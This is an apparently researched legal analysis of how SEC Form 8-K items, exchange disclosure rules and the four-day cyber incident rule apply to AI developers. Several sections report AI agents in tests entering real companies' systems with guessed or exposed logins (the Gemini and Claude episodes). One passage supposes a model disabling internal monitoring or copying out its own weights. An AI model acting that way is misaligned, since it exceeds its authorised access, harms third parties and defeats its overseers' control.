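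Anthropic's governance leaves a similar gap. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees. Anthropic would have to report it if the trust removed a director, but probably not if a trustee resigned in protest, since a trustee is neither a director nor an officer of the company. Anthropic's public-benefit purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, is in its certificate of incorporation. If Anthropic amended that purpose, it would have to report the change under Item 5.03, unless a proxy statement had already disclosed it to shareholders.

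The SEC can penalise a company that misses any of these reports. But for Items 1.01, 1.02 and 2.06, its rules protect the company from a Rule 10b-5 claim based solely on the missing report, at least until the next periodic report is due. The SEC provided this protection because those items require executives to make difficult judgements about materiality quickly.

### Items 7.01 and 8.01, and the meaning of "furnished"

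Two Form 8-K items let a company report news that no other item covers. Item 7.01 is for information a company publishes to comply with Regulation FD, or chooses to publish in the same way. Item 8.01, "Other Events", is for anything the company "deems of importance to security holders". Neither item requires a company to report a safety incident. Item 8.01 has no deadline of its own, so a company that uses it to report an incident can do so the same day or a month later.

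| Item | What it covers | A safety-related example | Must the company report? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | Material agreement made or amended | A cloud supplier demands new security terms | Yes | Filed |
| 1.02 | Material agreement ended early | A major customer cancels after an AI agent damages its systems | Yes | Filed |
| 2.06 | Material impairment | A write-down of an AI business bought at a high price | Yes | Filed |
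| 5.02 | Departure of a director or named officer | A director resigns over a model's release | Yes | Filed |
| 7.01 | Regulation FD disclosure | A press release about a delayed model | Only if Regulation FD requires it and the company uses no other public method | Furnished |
| 8.01 | Other events | An account of an incident and its repair | No | Filed |

"Filed" and "furnished" reports look alike on EDGAR, the SEC's public database, but the company faces more liability for a filed one. Section 18 of the 1934 Act lets investors sue over a misleading statement in a filed document if they relied on it and it affected the price they paid or received. To avoid liability, the company has to prove that it acted in good faith and did not know the statement was misleading, whereas under Rule 10b-5 investors have to prove the company's guilty state of mind. Few people sue under Section 18, because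 hardly anyone can show that they read the filing before trading.

Section 11 poses the greater liability risk. Established companies sell new shares using Form S-3, a short registration statement that automatically includes the reports they file later. A filed Form 8-K stating that a safeguard works can therefore become part of the registration statement, and buyers can then sue over an error in it without proving intent. A furnished report stays out unless the company chooses to include it. A newly listed company normally has to report for a year before it can use Form S-3, but Form S-8, which registers employees' shares, also includes later filings.

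Rule 10b-5 applies to both furnished and filed reports, so a company can face a fraud claim over a false statement about a safeguard even if it only furnished the statement. First American furnished its Form 8-K about the exposed images and still paid a penalty for weak controls. A cautious company might furnish its explanations and forecasts under Item 7.01 and file only the facts it has checked under Item 8.01.

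### The exchanges' rules on prompt disclosure

Stock exchange rules come closest to imposing a general duty to publish material news. All the currently listed developers trade on Nasdaq, whose Rule 5250(b)(1) requires a company, "except in unusual circumstances", to disclose promptly any material information that would reasonably be expected to affect the value of its shares or influence investors' decisions. The attached guidance, IM-5250-1, lists events that may qualify, including new products, developments with customers or suppliers, and significant legal or regulatory developments. The list is not exhaustive and does not include AI safety, but a test result that holds back a flagship model would fit the rule's general wording.

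Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that excuses it from some requirements about independent directors but not from Rule 5250(b)(1).

A company must also tell Nasdaq's MarketWatch department at least ten minutes before it releases material news between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time. For news released overnight, it must do so by 6:50 a.m. The notice gives Nasdaq's staff time to decide whether to halt trading until investors have had a chance to read the news. An AI developer's legal or investor relations team therefore has to know in advance when a system card or incident report will go online.

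IM-5250-1 allows a company to delay disclosure if it can keep the information confidential and immediate disclosure would damage its legitimate corporate objectives. An unrepaired weakness in a safeguard is a good candidate for delay, because publishing it would help attackers. Avoiding a fall in the share price is a much weaker reason, because it would let a company withhold any bad news.

The excuse weakens if rumours or unusual trading suggest that investors have learned of a development. Under Nasdaq's guidance, the company may then have to make a clear announcement, and sometimes it should deny a false rumour. Nolan reports that over the last weekend of November 2026, industry insiders were passing on a rumour that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm it, and some experts dismissed parts of it. The fraud rules allow a company to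 answer such a rumour with "no comment", but under Nasdaq's guidance it would also have to consider whether the rumour was moving its shares.

The New York Stock Exchange has similar rules, which would apply to OpenAI if it listed there. Under Section 202.05 of its Listed Company Manual, the exchange expects companies to quickly release any news that might reasonably be expected to materially affect the market for their shares. Section 202.06 requires ten minutes' notice for news released during trading or shortly before it. The exchange also asks companies to wait up to five minutes after the close before releasing news, while the closing price is settled.

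These rules go much further than Form 8-K, but the exchanges have few ways to enforce them. The main sanctions are a public reprimand and delisting, and delisting would hurt the shareholders the rules are meant to protect. Nasdaq also competes with the New York exchange for listings and earns fees from them, so it is hard to imagine it delisting a trillion-dollar company for publishing an evaluation result a month late. Shareholders generally cannot sue over a breach either, so a company's lawyers tend to take the ten-minute notice more seriously than the duty to disclose promptly.

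### Channels that count as public

Nasdaq accepts any method of publication that complies with Regulation FD. A company can comply by filing or furnishing a Form 8-K, or by using another method or combination of methods "reasonably designed to provide broad, non-exclusionary distribution" to the public. Companies traditionally issue a press release through a newswire, often attaching the same text to a Form 8-K.

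In 2008 the SEC issued guidance on when posting information on a company's website counts as public disclosure. The company has to consider whether investors recognise the site as a place where it publishes important news, whether posting there makes the information available to the market generally, and whether investors have had a reasonable time to absorb it. It helps if the company has told investors to look there, has regularly posted important news there, and knows that journalists and analysts pick it up.

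These conditions matter because AI developers publish so much safety information on research blogs and in system cards. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on its website on 30 July 2026 that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic was still private then. If it published material news of that kind today, it would need to be sure investors knew to check the page, or also issue a press release.

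KTVU reports that Google disclosed on 18 September 2026, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May. The gap of about four months does not show that Alphabet broke any rule, since the hacks may well have been immaterial to a company of its size. But a company that waits until a journalist asks about an incident loses control over when it becomes public.

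In April 2013 the SEC addressed executives' personal social media accounts in a report on Netflix. On 3 July 2012 Reed Hastings, then Netflix's chief executive, wrote on his personal Facebook page, which had more than 200,000 followers, that customers had watched more than a billion hours in June. Netflix issued no press release or Form 8-K, and it had never told investors to look for company news on his page. The shares, which had already been rising that morning, went from $70.45 at the time of the post to $81.72 at the close of the next trading day, a gain of 16%.

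The SEC brought no case against Hastings or Netflix. It used the report to explain that its 2008 guidance applies to social media, and that a company can use such channels if it tells investors in advance which ones it will use. Without that notice, an executive's personal page is unlikely to count as public disclosure, however many followers it has.

In November 2013 Tesla told investors in a Form 8-K that Elon Musk's Twitter account was a source of company news. This dealt with the problem of selective disclosure, but it also made Musk's casual posts official company statements. In August 2018 he tweeted that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him for fraud, alleging, among other things, that Nasdaq had received no advance notice, and Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, now has to decide whether to name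 his account as a source of news about xAI's safety.

### The training delay of 30 November 2026

Anthropic provided a test of these rules on its seventh day of trading, a Monday, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay of more than 4,000 words on his personal website. The essay called for an industry slowdown and more regulation, and revealed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's explanation that no specific incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Nolan adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

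The shares rose about 7% at the open, according to Nolan. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from during the day that had them up 8%, at $99. They closed at $106.45, up $14.57, or 15.9%, ABC News reports. Based on the share count behind the $1.1 trillion valuation at the offer price, the day's gain added roughly $190 billion to the company's value.

Form 8-K did not require a report, because a change to a training schedule is not one of the events that must be reported. Anthropic could have reported it voluntarily under Item 7.01 or 8.01. Neither ABC News nor Nolan mentions a Form 8-K, and both trace the news to the essay.

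Whether the essay was enough depends first on whether the delay was material. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also told investors in its prospectus that new models drive its revenue. Mowshowitz had read the October version to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. An investor who read it the same way would have learned something important on 30 November.

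There is a good counterargument that the essay's central fact may already have been public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported on the day of the listing that the prospectus had already disclosed that Anthropic delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect its weights from theft. If that was the same delay, it was already part of the total mix of information, and the essay added the January date, the work on alignment and the possibility of an extension.

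The jump in the share price does not settle the matter, because the shares had traded only briefly and the encryption rumour had been circulating all weekend. Investors may also have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic was managing its risks, or was confident enough of its lead to wait. The rules on prompt and fair disclosure apply to good news as well as bad, so a safety decision that raises the share price needs the same care as one that lowers it.

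If the delay was material, Amodei's website had to be a recognised channel or Anthropic had to publish the news in some other way at the same time. If the company had told investors beforehand to look for its news on his site, the essay alone might have complied. Without that notice, his position resembled Hastings's, though it was somewhat stronger. Amodei's essays regularly get wide press coverage, which counts in a company's favour under the 2008 guidance, and this one came out before the market opened. The SEC chose not to charge Netflix in 2013, so it seems unlikely to pursue Anthropic over this. Furnishing a one-page Form 8-K with a link to the essay would have removed the doubt with little effort. If the news was material, Anthropic also had to give Nasdaq ten minutes' notice, wherever the essay appeared.

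### How little reaches the filings

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured how often AI incidents appear in SEC filings. They started with the 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from media reports. They could confidently match 307 of these to 21 American companies listed in the US, including 86 to Alphabet and 81 to Meta. For each matched incident, they searched the company's Forms 8-K, 10-K and 10-Q from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

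| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or an investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the harm in the incident. The others matched only one. For example, a company whose chatbot gave dangerous advice might warn about chatbots in general, or about harm to users from some other product.

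Most of the seven disclosed incidents had a financial cost or a formal legal consequence. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million at Cruise, its self-driving car business. Severity had no detectable effect on disclosure. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 incidents rated severe and 4 of the 215 rated limited. With only seven disclosures, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Its ratings also measure harm to the people affected, which may have little to do with the cost to shareholders.

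The study's breakdown by company implies that the five companies with the most incidents (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Microsoft and Amazon) disclosed 3 of 254, while the other sixteen disclosed 4 of 53. Size is a plausible explanation, because a loss that would alarm a small company's investors would be negligible for Alphabet. Smaller companies' incidents may also reach the database only when they are serious.

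Chincholikar and Chawla acknowledge several limits to their figures. The database is unlikely to include incidents that never reached the press. The researchers excluded private companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic. They did not search company websites, earnings calls or press releases outside the filings, so a company that described an incident fully on its blog could still count as silent. They also did not check whether a general warning was added after the incident or had been there for years.

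They also tested their search by reading every relevant filing for 40 incidents where they had found no specific disclosure. They found no missed disclosures, and calculated that the miss rate is likely no more than 7.2%. Even if that rate applied to all 300 such incidents, they would have missed about 22 disclosures, and companies would still have disclosed fewer than one incident in ten. But the check is weaker than it sounds, because half of the 40 came from the small group of 22 incidents with no related language at all.

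These figures show that an investor cannot use SEC filings as a record of AI incidents, even serious ones. They do not show that companies broke the law, and the study does not claim that they do, since many incidents in the database were small or had little financial effect on the company involved.

The other large study, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), is a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council. It covers everything companies reported about AI on Form 8-K between November 2022 and September 2025, which came to 7,856 reports from 1,741 companies. Most concerned commercial matters such as licensing and cloud agreements. A small language model, GPT-5 nano, classified 4,952 of the reports as positive in tone, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral, so about two-thirds of those it could classify were positive.

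The brief's conclusion that safety "rarely" features in these reports is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. An earlier version, the Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), made the same point but noted that the team had not yet done a full textual analysis. The October brief added the ratings for tone, but a report can be negative for reasons unrelated to safety, and neither version counted safety incidents.

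Strauss and colleagues also found that companies used Item 8.01 more than any other item for AI news, and took this as a sign that companies did not know where to put it. A simpler explanation is that the form tells companies to use Item 8.01 for important news that has no item of its own. The small number of reports from large companies is harder to explain. The companies whose AI work matters most to the market hardly used the form to describe it. Over almost three years, Amazon made 14 AI-related reports on Form 8-K, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet 9.

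### Proposals for an AI incident item

Strauss and colleagues propose adding an item to Form 8-K for material AI incidents, modelled on Item 1.05. A company would have to report any AI failure or change that meaningfully affected its operations, customers, compliance or financial results. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, and the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. They would also add a section on how the company manages AI to the annual report, and ask the SEC for guidance on which AI events are likely to be material.

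The case for the item is that it would give companies a deadline and a heading, which voluntary reporting under Item 8.01 lacks. Investors could find and compare the reports, and a company could not satisfy the rule with a general warning in its risk factors. According to the brief, the cybersecurity rule has already made reports of cyber incidents faster and easier to compare.

But the proposed trigger would miss much of what worries people about frontier AI. When a developer's agent hacks another company during a test, most of the harm may fall on the victim. The effect on the developer's customers and results could be too small for the item to apply. The few incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla found in filings had mostly cost the company money or brought legal trouble, which are roughly the harms the proposed item would cover. The item would probably get those incidents disclosed sooner,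 but add fewer new disclosures than its supporters hope. A rule that covered the hacks would have to depend on harm to others, and securities law is poorly suited to that because its test is what matters to investors.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee made a more modest proposal on 4 December 2025. It recommended guidance that would have companies define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", disclose any board oversight of how they deploy it, and report its material effects on their internal operations and products. The committee cited a finding that only 15% of S&P 500 companies disclosed anything about board oversight of AI. According to Mondaq (2025), the disclosures would fit into existing items of Regulation S-K, companies would have up to a year to prepare, and the committee did not ask for a new Form 8-K item. The recommendations were aimed mostly at companies that use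 AI, so an AI developer's evaluation results would get no special treatment.

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins argued that the existing principles are enough and urged the agency not to write "prescriptive disclosure requirements" each time something new affects companies. Commissioner Peirce asked whether the SEC should force uniform reporting on industries that use AI in different ways. Their position has some logic because the materiality test already covers AI and a fixed definition of the technology would date quickly. It is a stronger argument against the committee's proposals than against a Form 8-K item for incidents. Companies can use the materiality test to judge whether news is important, but outside the periodic reports and the Form 8-K list, the test seldom sets a date for publishing it.

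With the Commission unlikely to act, the most usable part of the brief may be its list of warning signs for companies to monitor internally. These include unusual changes in the rates of harmful outputs and successful jailbreaks, and changes to a model's guardrails that could affect how often it causes harm. The brief suggests statistically significant departures from past levels as one reason to alert the people who decide on disclosure. That is compatible with Matrixx, which held that materiality does not require statistical significance, as long as the company never uses the threshold as a reason to ignore a finding. A listed developer can adopt such a list without waiting for the SEC, and can decide in advance which results it would disclose under Item 8.01.

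## Applying the four-day cyber incident rule

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a listed company to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. Item 8.01 has no such deadline. Item 1.05 suits some AI incidents well, above all the theft of model weights, but it is a poor fit for the 2026 episodes in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers during tests.

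The SEC adopted the item in July 2023, and it has applied since 18 December of that year. In the accompanying release, the SEC (2023) said that companies were still under-reporting breaches despite its guidance in 2011 and 2018. It also cited evidence that late reporting leaves shares mispriced, which lets hackers, employees and others trade before the public knows.

### From discovery to filing

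A company that discovers an incident must judge whether it is material, under the same Supreme Court test that applies to any other finding, but discovery does not start the four-day clock. An instruction to the item, reproduced in Holland & Knight (2023), requires the company to make the materiality judgement "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident".

The SEC first proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable", but changed the wording to "without unreasonable delay" after companies objected that they would have to draw conclusions from too little information. It gave examples of such delay. If a board committee makes the decision, the company may not put off the meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene. It also may not extend its deadlines for assessing incidents, or add steps to its procedures, to delay the decision. A company that follows its normal practices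 will have shown good faith.

The company can decide whether an incident is material before it has all the facts. The SEC wrote that if intruders reach what a company regards as its "crown jewels", the company may know enough to call the incident material while it is still working out how much they took. The weights of an AI developer's best model surely belong in that category.

Suppose a listed developer finds on Monday 7 December 2026 that someone has copied the weights of its flagship model. Its disclosure committee meets on Thursday 17 December and decides that the theft is material. The four business days start on Friday and exclude the weekend, so the filing is due on Wednesday 23 December. Had the committee decided a week earlier, the deadline would have been 16 December. The four-day rule therefore allows 16 days between discovery and disclosure in this example, and the SEC would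 want to know what the company did in the ten days before the committee met.

The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact or reasonably likely impact on the company. That impact includes harm to finances, reputation, customer relationships or competitiveness, and the prospect of lawsuits or investigations. The SEC dropped an earlier plan to make every company state whether the incident was continuing, whether it had been fixed and whether data had been compromised. But a company must still describe the theft of data if the theft makes the incident material.

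Companies seldom know everything by the deadline. When they don't, the filing must identify what is missing, and the company must amend it within four business days of learning the missing information. If the invented developer established on Tuesday 12 January 2027 that a competitor was running the stolen model, the amendment would be due on Tuesday 19 January, because Monday 18 January is Martin Luther King Day and doesn't count as a business day.

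Microsoft, a listed developer, detected on 12 January 2024 that state-backed hackers had been reading the email of some senior staff. It filed under Item 1.05 on 19 January, four business days after detection. In March it amended the report to add that the hackers had used what they found to reach source code and internal systems.

Under another instruction, a company need not describe its planned response or its systems' weaknesses "in such detail as would impede the registrant's response or remediation of the incident". A developer can therefore report that someone stole its weights without explaining how, but it can't delay reporting the theft until it has fixed the vulnerability. Many companies asked the SEC to allow this delay, arguing that a public report tips off the attackers. The SEC acknowledged that some risk of this remained but said investors' need for timely news justified it.

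Item 1.05 reports are filed rather than furnished, so they carry heavier liability. The SEC softened the consequences of filing late. A late report does not make a company ineligible for Form S-3, the short registration form, and the company gets the same limited protection from Rule 10b-5 claims as it does for a missed report on a material agreement.

### Postponing a filing for national security or public safety

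The only general way to postpone an Item 1.05 filing is for the US Attorney General to determine that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and to notify the SEC in writing. The delay comes in stages, which would run as follows from the hypothetical developer's 23 December deadline.

| Stage | Permitted ground | Maximum length | Could run to |
|---|---|---|---|
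| First delay | National security or public safety | 30 days | 22 January 2027 |
| Extension | National security or public safety | 30 days | 21 February 2027 |
| Final extension, in extraordinary circumstances | National security only | 60 days | 22 April 2027 |

The Attorney General can delay a filing for up to 120 days, or 60 if the concern is public safety alone. After that, only the SEC can grant more time, by special order.

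According to the SEC staff interpretations that PwC reproduces, a company that asks for a delay must still file on time unless the Attorney General's determination reaches the SEC before the deadline. In practice, the company has to contact the FBI or another agency as soon as it decides that the incident is material, which leaves the Justice Department four business days to act on preliminary information.

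SIFMA, which represents securities firms, and four banking trade associations called this process too narrow and complex in *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter to the SEC. They added that federal agencies work at limited capacity during government shutdowns, which could complicate a process that has to move quickly, and that most state data breach laws let law enforcement delay a notice more easily.

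Companies have made very few of these delays public. The first well-known one was AT&T's, after hackers copied records of the calls and texts of nearly all its wireless customers in April 2024. The Justice Department approved a delay in May and another in June, and AT&T reported the theft on 12 July. SEC staff later wrote to the company about its report. According to Cooley's *Cybersecurity Form 8-Ks*, they asked only for clarity on whether the incident was material and did not question the delay.

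F5, which makes equipment that manages and protects internet traffic, faced a problem closer to an AI developer's. In August 2025 it learned that state-backed hackers had stolen source code and details of flaws it had not yet fixed. The Justice Department approved a delay in September, and F5 announced the theft on 15 October together with fixes for its customers. A developer whose stolen files included unpatched weaknesses in its safeguards could make a similar request. But even if the theft gravely threatened public safety, the developer would have to show that announcing it would also be dangerous.

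### Which AI incidents count

Item 1.05 uses the definition of a cybersecurity incident in Item 106 of Regulation S-K (eCFR, *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*). The definition covers an "unauthorized occurrence", or a series of related ones, "on or conducted through" the information systems of the company that files the reports. The occurrence must jeopardize the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of those systems or of information held in them. A problem on the developer's computers therefore counts only if it endangers the developer's own systems or information.

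The theft of model weights easily meets the rule's definition of a cybersecurity incident, because the weights are information in the company's systems and an outsider who copies them breaches their confidentiality. The developer can judge the theft material before it causes any harm. The SEC used stolen intellectual property as its example of such an incident, because the company can foresee that the thief will sell it.

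An insider leak usually qualifies too. The definition does not require an outside attacker, and an employee who may use the weights at work has no authority to send them to a rival. The SEC also treats accidents as unauthorized occurrences, so the definition would cover an engineer who accidentally left a folder of weights open to the internet. A harder case is an employee who remembers a worrying evaluation result and describes it to a journalist. That may be a serious breach of confidence, but it did not happen on or through the company's information systems, as the definition requires.

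The rule can cover a breach at a supplier because its definition of information systems includes those "owned or used by the registrant". AI developers rent much of their computing power, and several keep their models on computers that belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The SEC refused to exempt such systems, reasoning that a company could otherwise escape the rule by contracting out all its information technology. Depending on the facts, the supplier, the customer, both or neither may have to report. The customer can generally rely on what its supplier tells it through their usual channels and need not investigate further. The notification clause in a cloud contract is therefore important, because a developer must know about an incident before it can judge whether to report it.

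When criminals jailbreak a model and use it to attack a hospital, the occurrence is arguably unauthorized, because they have broken the developer's terms of use on the developer's systems. But the service still works, nobody has read another customer's data, and the weights have not been taken. In computer security, damage to a system's "integrity" normally means tampering with data or software, and a jailbreak changes neither, so it would stretch the term to include defeating a safeguard. The developer therefore probably hasn't suffered a cyber incident. It would have if the prompt had made the model reveal other users' conversations, or if the criminals had got in through stolen customer accounts. The hospital's owner, if listed, has suffered an incident on any reading of the rule.

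When a model leaves its test environment and enters another company's systems, the event also meets only part of the definition of a cybersecurity incident. The intrusion is conducted through the developer's computers, and the developer did not intend it. But the systems and information in danger belong to the victim. The developer does not "use" those systems in the required sense either, because the definition covers only resources organised to handle the developer's own information and support its operations. The developer therefore probably has no cybersecurity incident to report unless its own systems or information were also exposed, for instance because the model switched off internal monitoring or copied its own weights out. A listed victim has an incident as soon as the model gets in, and must decide whether it is material.

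The SEC wrote the rule to tell shareholders of hacked companies how badly those companies had been hurt. This is why, backwards as it seems, the company that caused the break-in may stay silent while its victim may have to report.

### The Gemini intrusions

An incident involving Google's main AI model, Gemini, tested that boundary in May 2026. Irregular, an Israeli company that evaluates the hacking skills of AI models for several developers, had asked Gemini to retrieve information from software run by a fictional company. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the test environment had an internet connection that Irregular had not intended. In separate runs, Gemini used guessed or publicly exposed login details to enter protected systems at three real companies. According to Google's account in Asianet Newsable, it stopped each time once it identified the organisation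 as real.

Irregular told Google about the intrusions at the end of July. Google made sure the three companies knew, notified federal authorities and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing, but it published nothing. The Wall Street Journal contacted Google in mid-September, and Google confirmed the intrusions on Friday 18 September, about seven weeks after learning of them.

Google said it had not told the public because the model had done no harm and had stopped. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which security researchers look for weaknesses in a company's systems and report them. It also said this was not a case of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, because its safety measures had helped Gemini stop. Google said the model was not its newest but did not name it. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said the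 model had "acted appropriately".

The criticism was mainly about Google's silence. By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, and Sabin (2026), in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*, noted that Google had been one of the only labs yet to do so. The comparison with a bug bounty is also weak, because a company that runs one invites researchers in, and none of the three hacked companies had agreed to let Gemini try its passwords. Google itself made the finding of no harm and would not identify the companies, so outsiders could not check it.

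Irregular had a better defence of the delay. According to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*, it said the case was the same issue that the labs had already reported and "does not represent a materially separate incident". News reports in August had revealed that a contractor's faulty test setup let several models onto the internet, but not that Gemini was among them. A customer choosing between models might have wanted to know that.

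Google's reasons carry different weight under securities law from the weight Google gave them. Whether the model was misaligned is irrelevant to Item 1.05. The fact that the model stopped is not decisive, because SEC staff have advised, in the context of ransomware, that a company must still judge whether an incident was material after it has ended, as JD Supra summarises. The lack of harm does count, because it makes the incident less likely to be material.

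Google's strongest legal argument is that the endangered systems belonged to others, so it had no cybersecurity incident to assess. One could respond that Irregular's test environment was itself a system Google "used", and that an accidental internet connection compromised it. That reading is possible, particularly if the environment held an unreleased model or confidential test data. Google would then have had to decide whether the incident was material, and it would almost certainly have decided that it was not. For a company of Alphabet's size, three brief intrusions with no reported loss fall far short of changing the total mix of information.

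Investors seem to have agreed. Alphabet's shares were up 0.25% in after-hours trading on the Friday, and Holloway (2026), in *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved*, reported no reaction. The shares were higher on Monday, according to finanzen.at's *Alphabet-Aktie dennoch fester* (2026), even though Ireland's data protection regulator had just announced a fine of more than €400 million against Google. A flat share price is weak evidence on its own, but here it fits the other facts, including that investors had already absorbed several similar incidents.

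If any of the three victims is listed in the US, Item 1.05 applied to it as usual, and its duty to assess materiality began when it discovered the intrusion, which may have been when Google or Irregular contacted it. For most companies, a brief intrusion by a model that then withdrew would be immaterial, but a small company that sells security or holds medical records might find it material. Google's decision not to name the companies spared them embarrassment, but it also left investors unable to tell whether they own shares in one of them.

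The rule did not discourage Google from warning people quickly. The SEC said in 2023 that a company may alert similar companies and the government as soon as it discovers an incident, before deciding whether the incident is material, and that the warning does not by itself indicate materiality. The company must keep making progress on its own assessment in the meantime.

### What companies have filed

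Few companies have reported incidents under Item 1.05, and new reports have become less frequent. Twenty-six companies had reported by 11 February 2025, nearly 14 months after the rule took effect, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025). Several of the earliest reports said the incident had caused no material impact, which puzzled investors because the item is only for material incidents.

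In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, clarified that companies should use Item 1.05 only for incidents they have judged material, and could report others under Item 8.01. He warned that a company that reports an incident under Item 8.01 before judging its materiality must still make that judgement without unreasonable delay (Gerding, 2024).

Companies followed the advice. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that reported a new incident on Form 8-K between April 2024 and February 2025, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. The trade associations' letter of April 2026 counted about 50 cyber reports under Item 8.01 since Gerding's statement, and found that filings under Item 1.05 fell by more than half from 2024 to 2025.

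If an AI developer finds an intrusion and is unsure how serious it is, the figures suggest it will probably publish a short account under Item 8.01 and may follow it with a report under Item 1.05. An investor who searches only for Item 1.05 will miss most of what companies report.

### Penalties for misleading accounts of a breach

The SEC's best-known penalties over breach disclosure were for what companies had told investors about an attack. In October 2024 the agency settled with four technology companies that hackers had reached through compromised SolarWinds software. The incidents predated Item 1.05, so the cases rested on older rules against misleading statements.

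| Company | Penalty | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions that had taken gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | Reported access to a limited number of emails when it knew hackers had also reached at least 145 shared files |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Described intrusions and their risks only in generic terms |
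| Mimecast | $990,000 | Did not disclose what kind of code the hackers took or how many encrypted credentials they reached |

Unisys's penalty also covered weak disclosure controls. None of the four admitted or denied the findings. In December 2024 the bank group Flagstar paid $3.55 million over its statements about a 2021 breach that exposed the personal information of about 1.5 million people.

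Avaya's case is especially relevant to an AI developer, because a report that intruders reached "some research files" may be accurate and still badly mislead investors if the files included model weights. Unisys's mistake is just as easy to repeat. AI companies' filings routinely warn that someone might steal their models, and a company needs to revise that warning after a theft so that it no longer describes the risk as hypothetical.

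Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, opposed the October cases. They argued that the agency should treat companies hit by cyberattacks "as victims of a crime, rather than perpetrators of one", as quoted in the trade associations' letter. Both are still commissioners, and the SEC has since dropped its case against SolarWinds itself, so penalties for a clumsy but honest description look less likely than they did in 2024. But the rules have not changed, and shareholders can bring fraud claims even if the SEC does not act.

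### The campaign to repeal the rule

On 22 May 2025 the five trade associations petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. They repeated the request in a letter of 10 April 2026 and asked the agency to repeal Item 106 as well. Item 106 contains the definition and also requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk, what the board oversees and which managers are responsible. Anthropic will have to include this description in its first annual report.

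The associations object mainly to the timing. A four-day deadline can force a company to announce an attack that is still going on, while government agencies are trying to warn other targets. Banks already report incidents confidentially under at least ten federal requirements, which the associations consider the better way to organise a defence. They add that criminals use the rule to extort victims, threatening to report them to the SEC unless they pay. In November 2023, weeks before the rule took effect, one gang reported the software company MeridianLink for failing to file.

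The complaint about timing is a serious one for AI developers, because stolen weights or broken safeguards could endanger people far beyond the company. But the four-business-day period starts only when the company decides that an incident is material, and the instruction on technical detail already keeps the most useful information from attackers. The extortion argument is weaker than it seems, because criminals can threaten to publicise a breach whatever the SEC requires, and they lose that threat once the company has reported the breach.

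SIFMA and the other associations also treat the move from Item 1.05 to Item 8.01 as proof that companies can manage without a dedicated item, and would rely on Item 8.01 and periodic reports instead. But SEC staff had advised companies to report immaterial incidents under Item 8.01, which should have reduced Item 1.05 filings, so the fall doesn't show that the item is unnecessary. If Item 1.05 were repealed, a company that learned of a material theft in January could also wait until its next quarterly report to disclose it.

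Few organisations have commented on the petition. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists one letter from a bank, one from the National Association of Manufacturers, and one of 17 July 2025 from Consumer Reports, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Secure Resilient Future Foundation. The last four represent consumers and the public more than shareholders, and no investors' association is listed. When the SEC first proposed the rule, however, its Investor Advisory Committee supported mandatory incident reports. It also wanted companies to explain the main factors behind each materiality decision, but the SEC did not adopt that requirement.

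The rule is still in force in December 2026. CustomsMobile's *§ 229.106*, a copy of the federal regulations checked on 13 July, shows Item 106 unchanged. Repealing it would require the SEC to publish a proposal, take comments and vote. By late November, the SEC's review of Regulation S-K had produced no proposal on the risk and governance rules. Such a proposal is plausible in 2027 because Chairman Atkins has said he dislikes disclosure rules for single topics.

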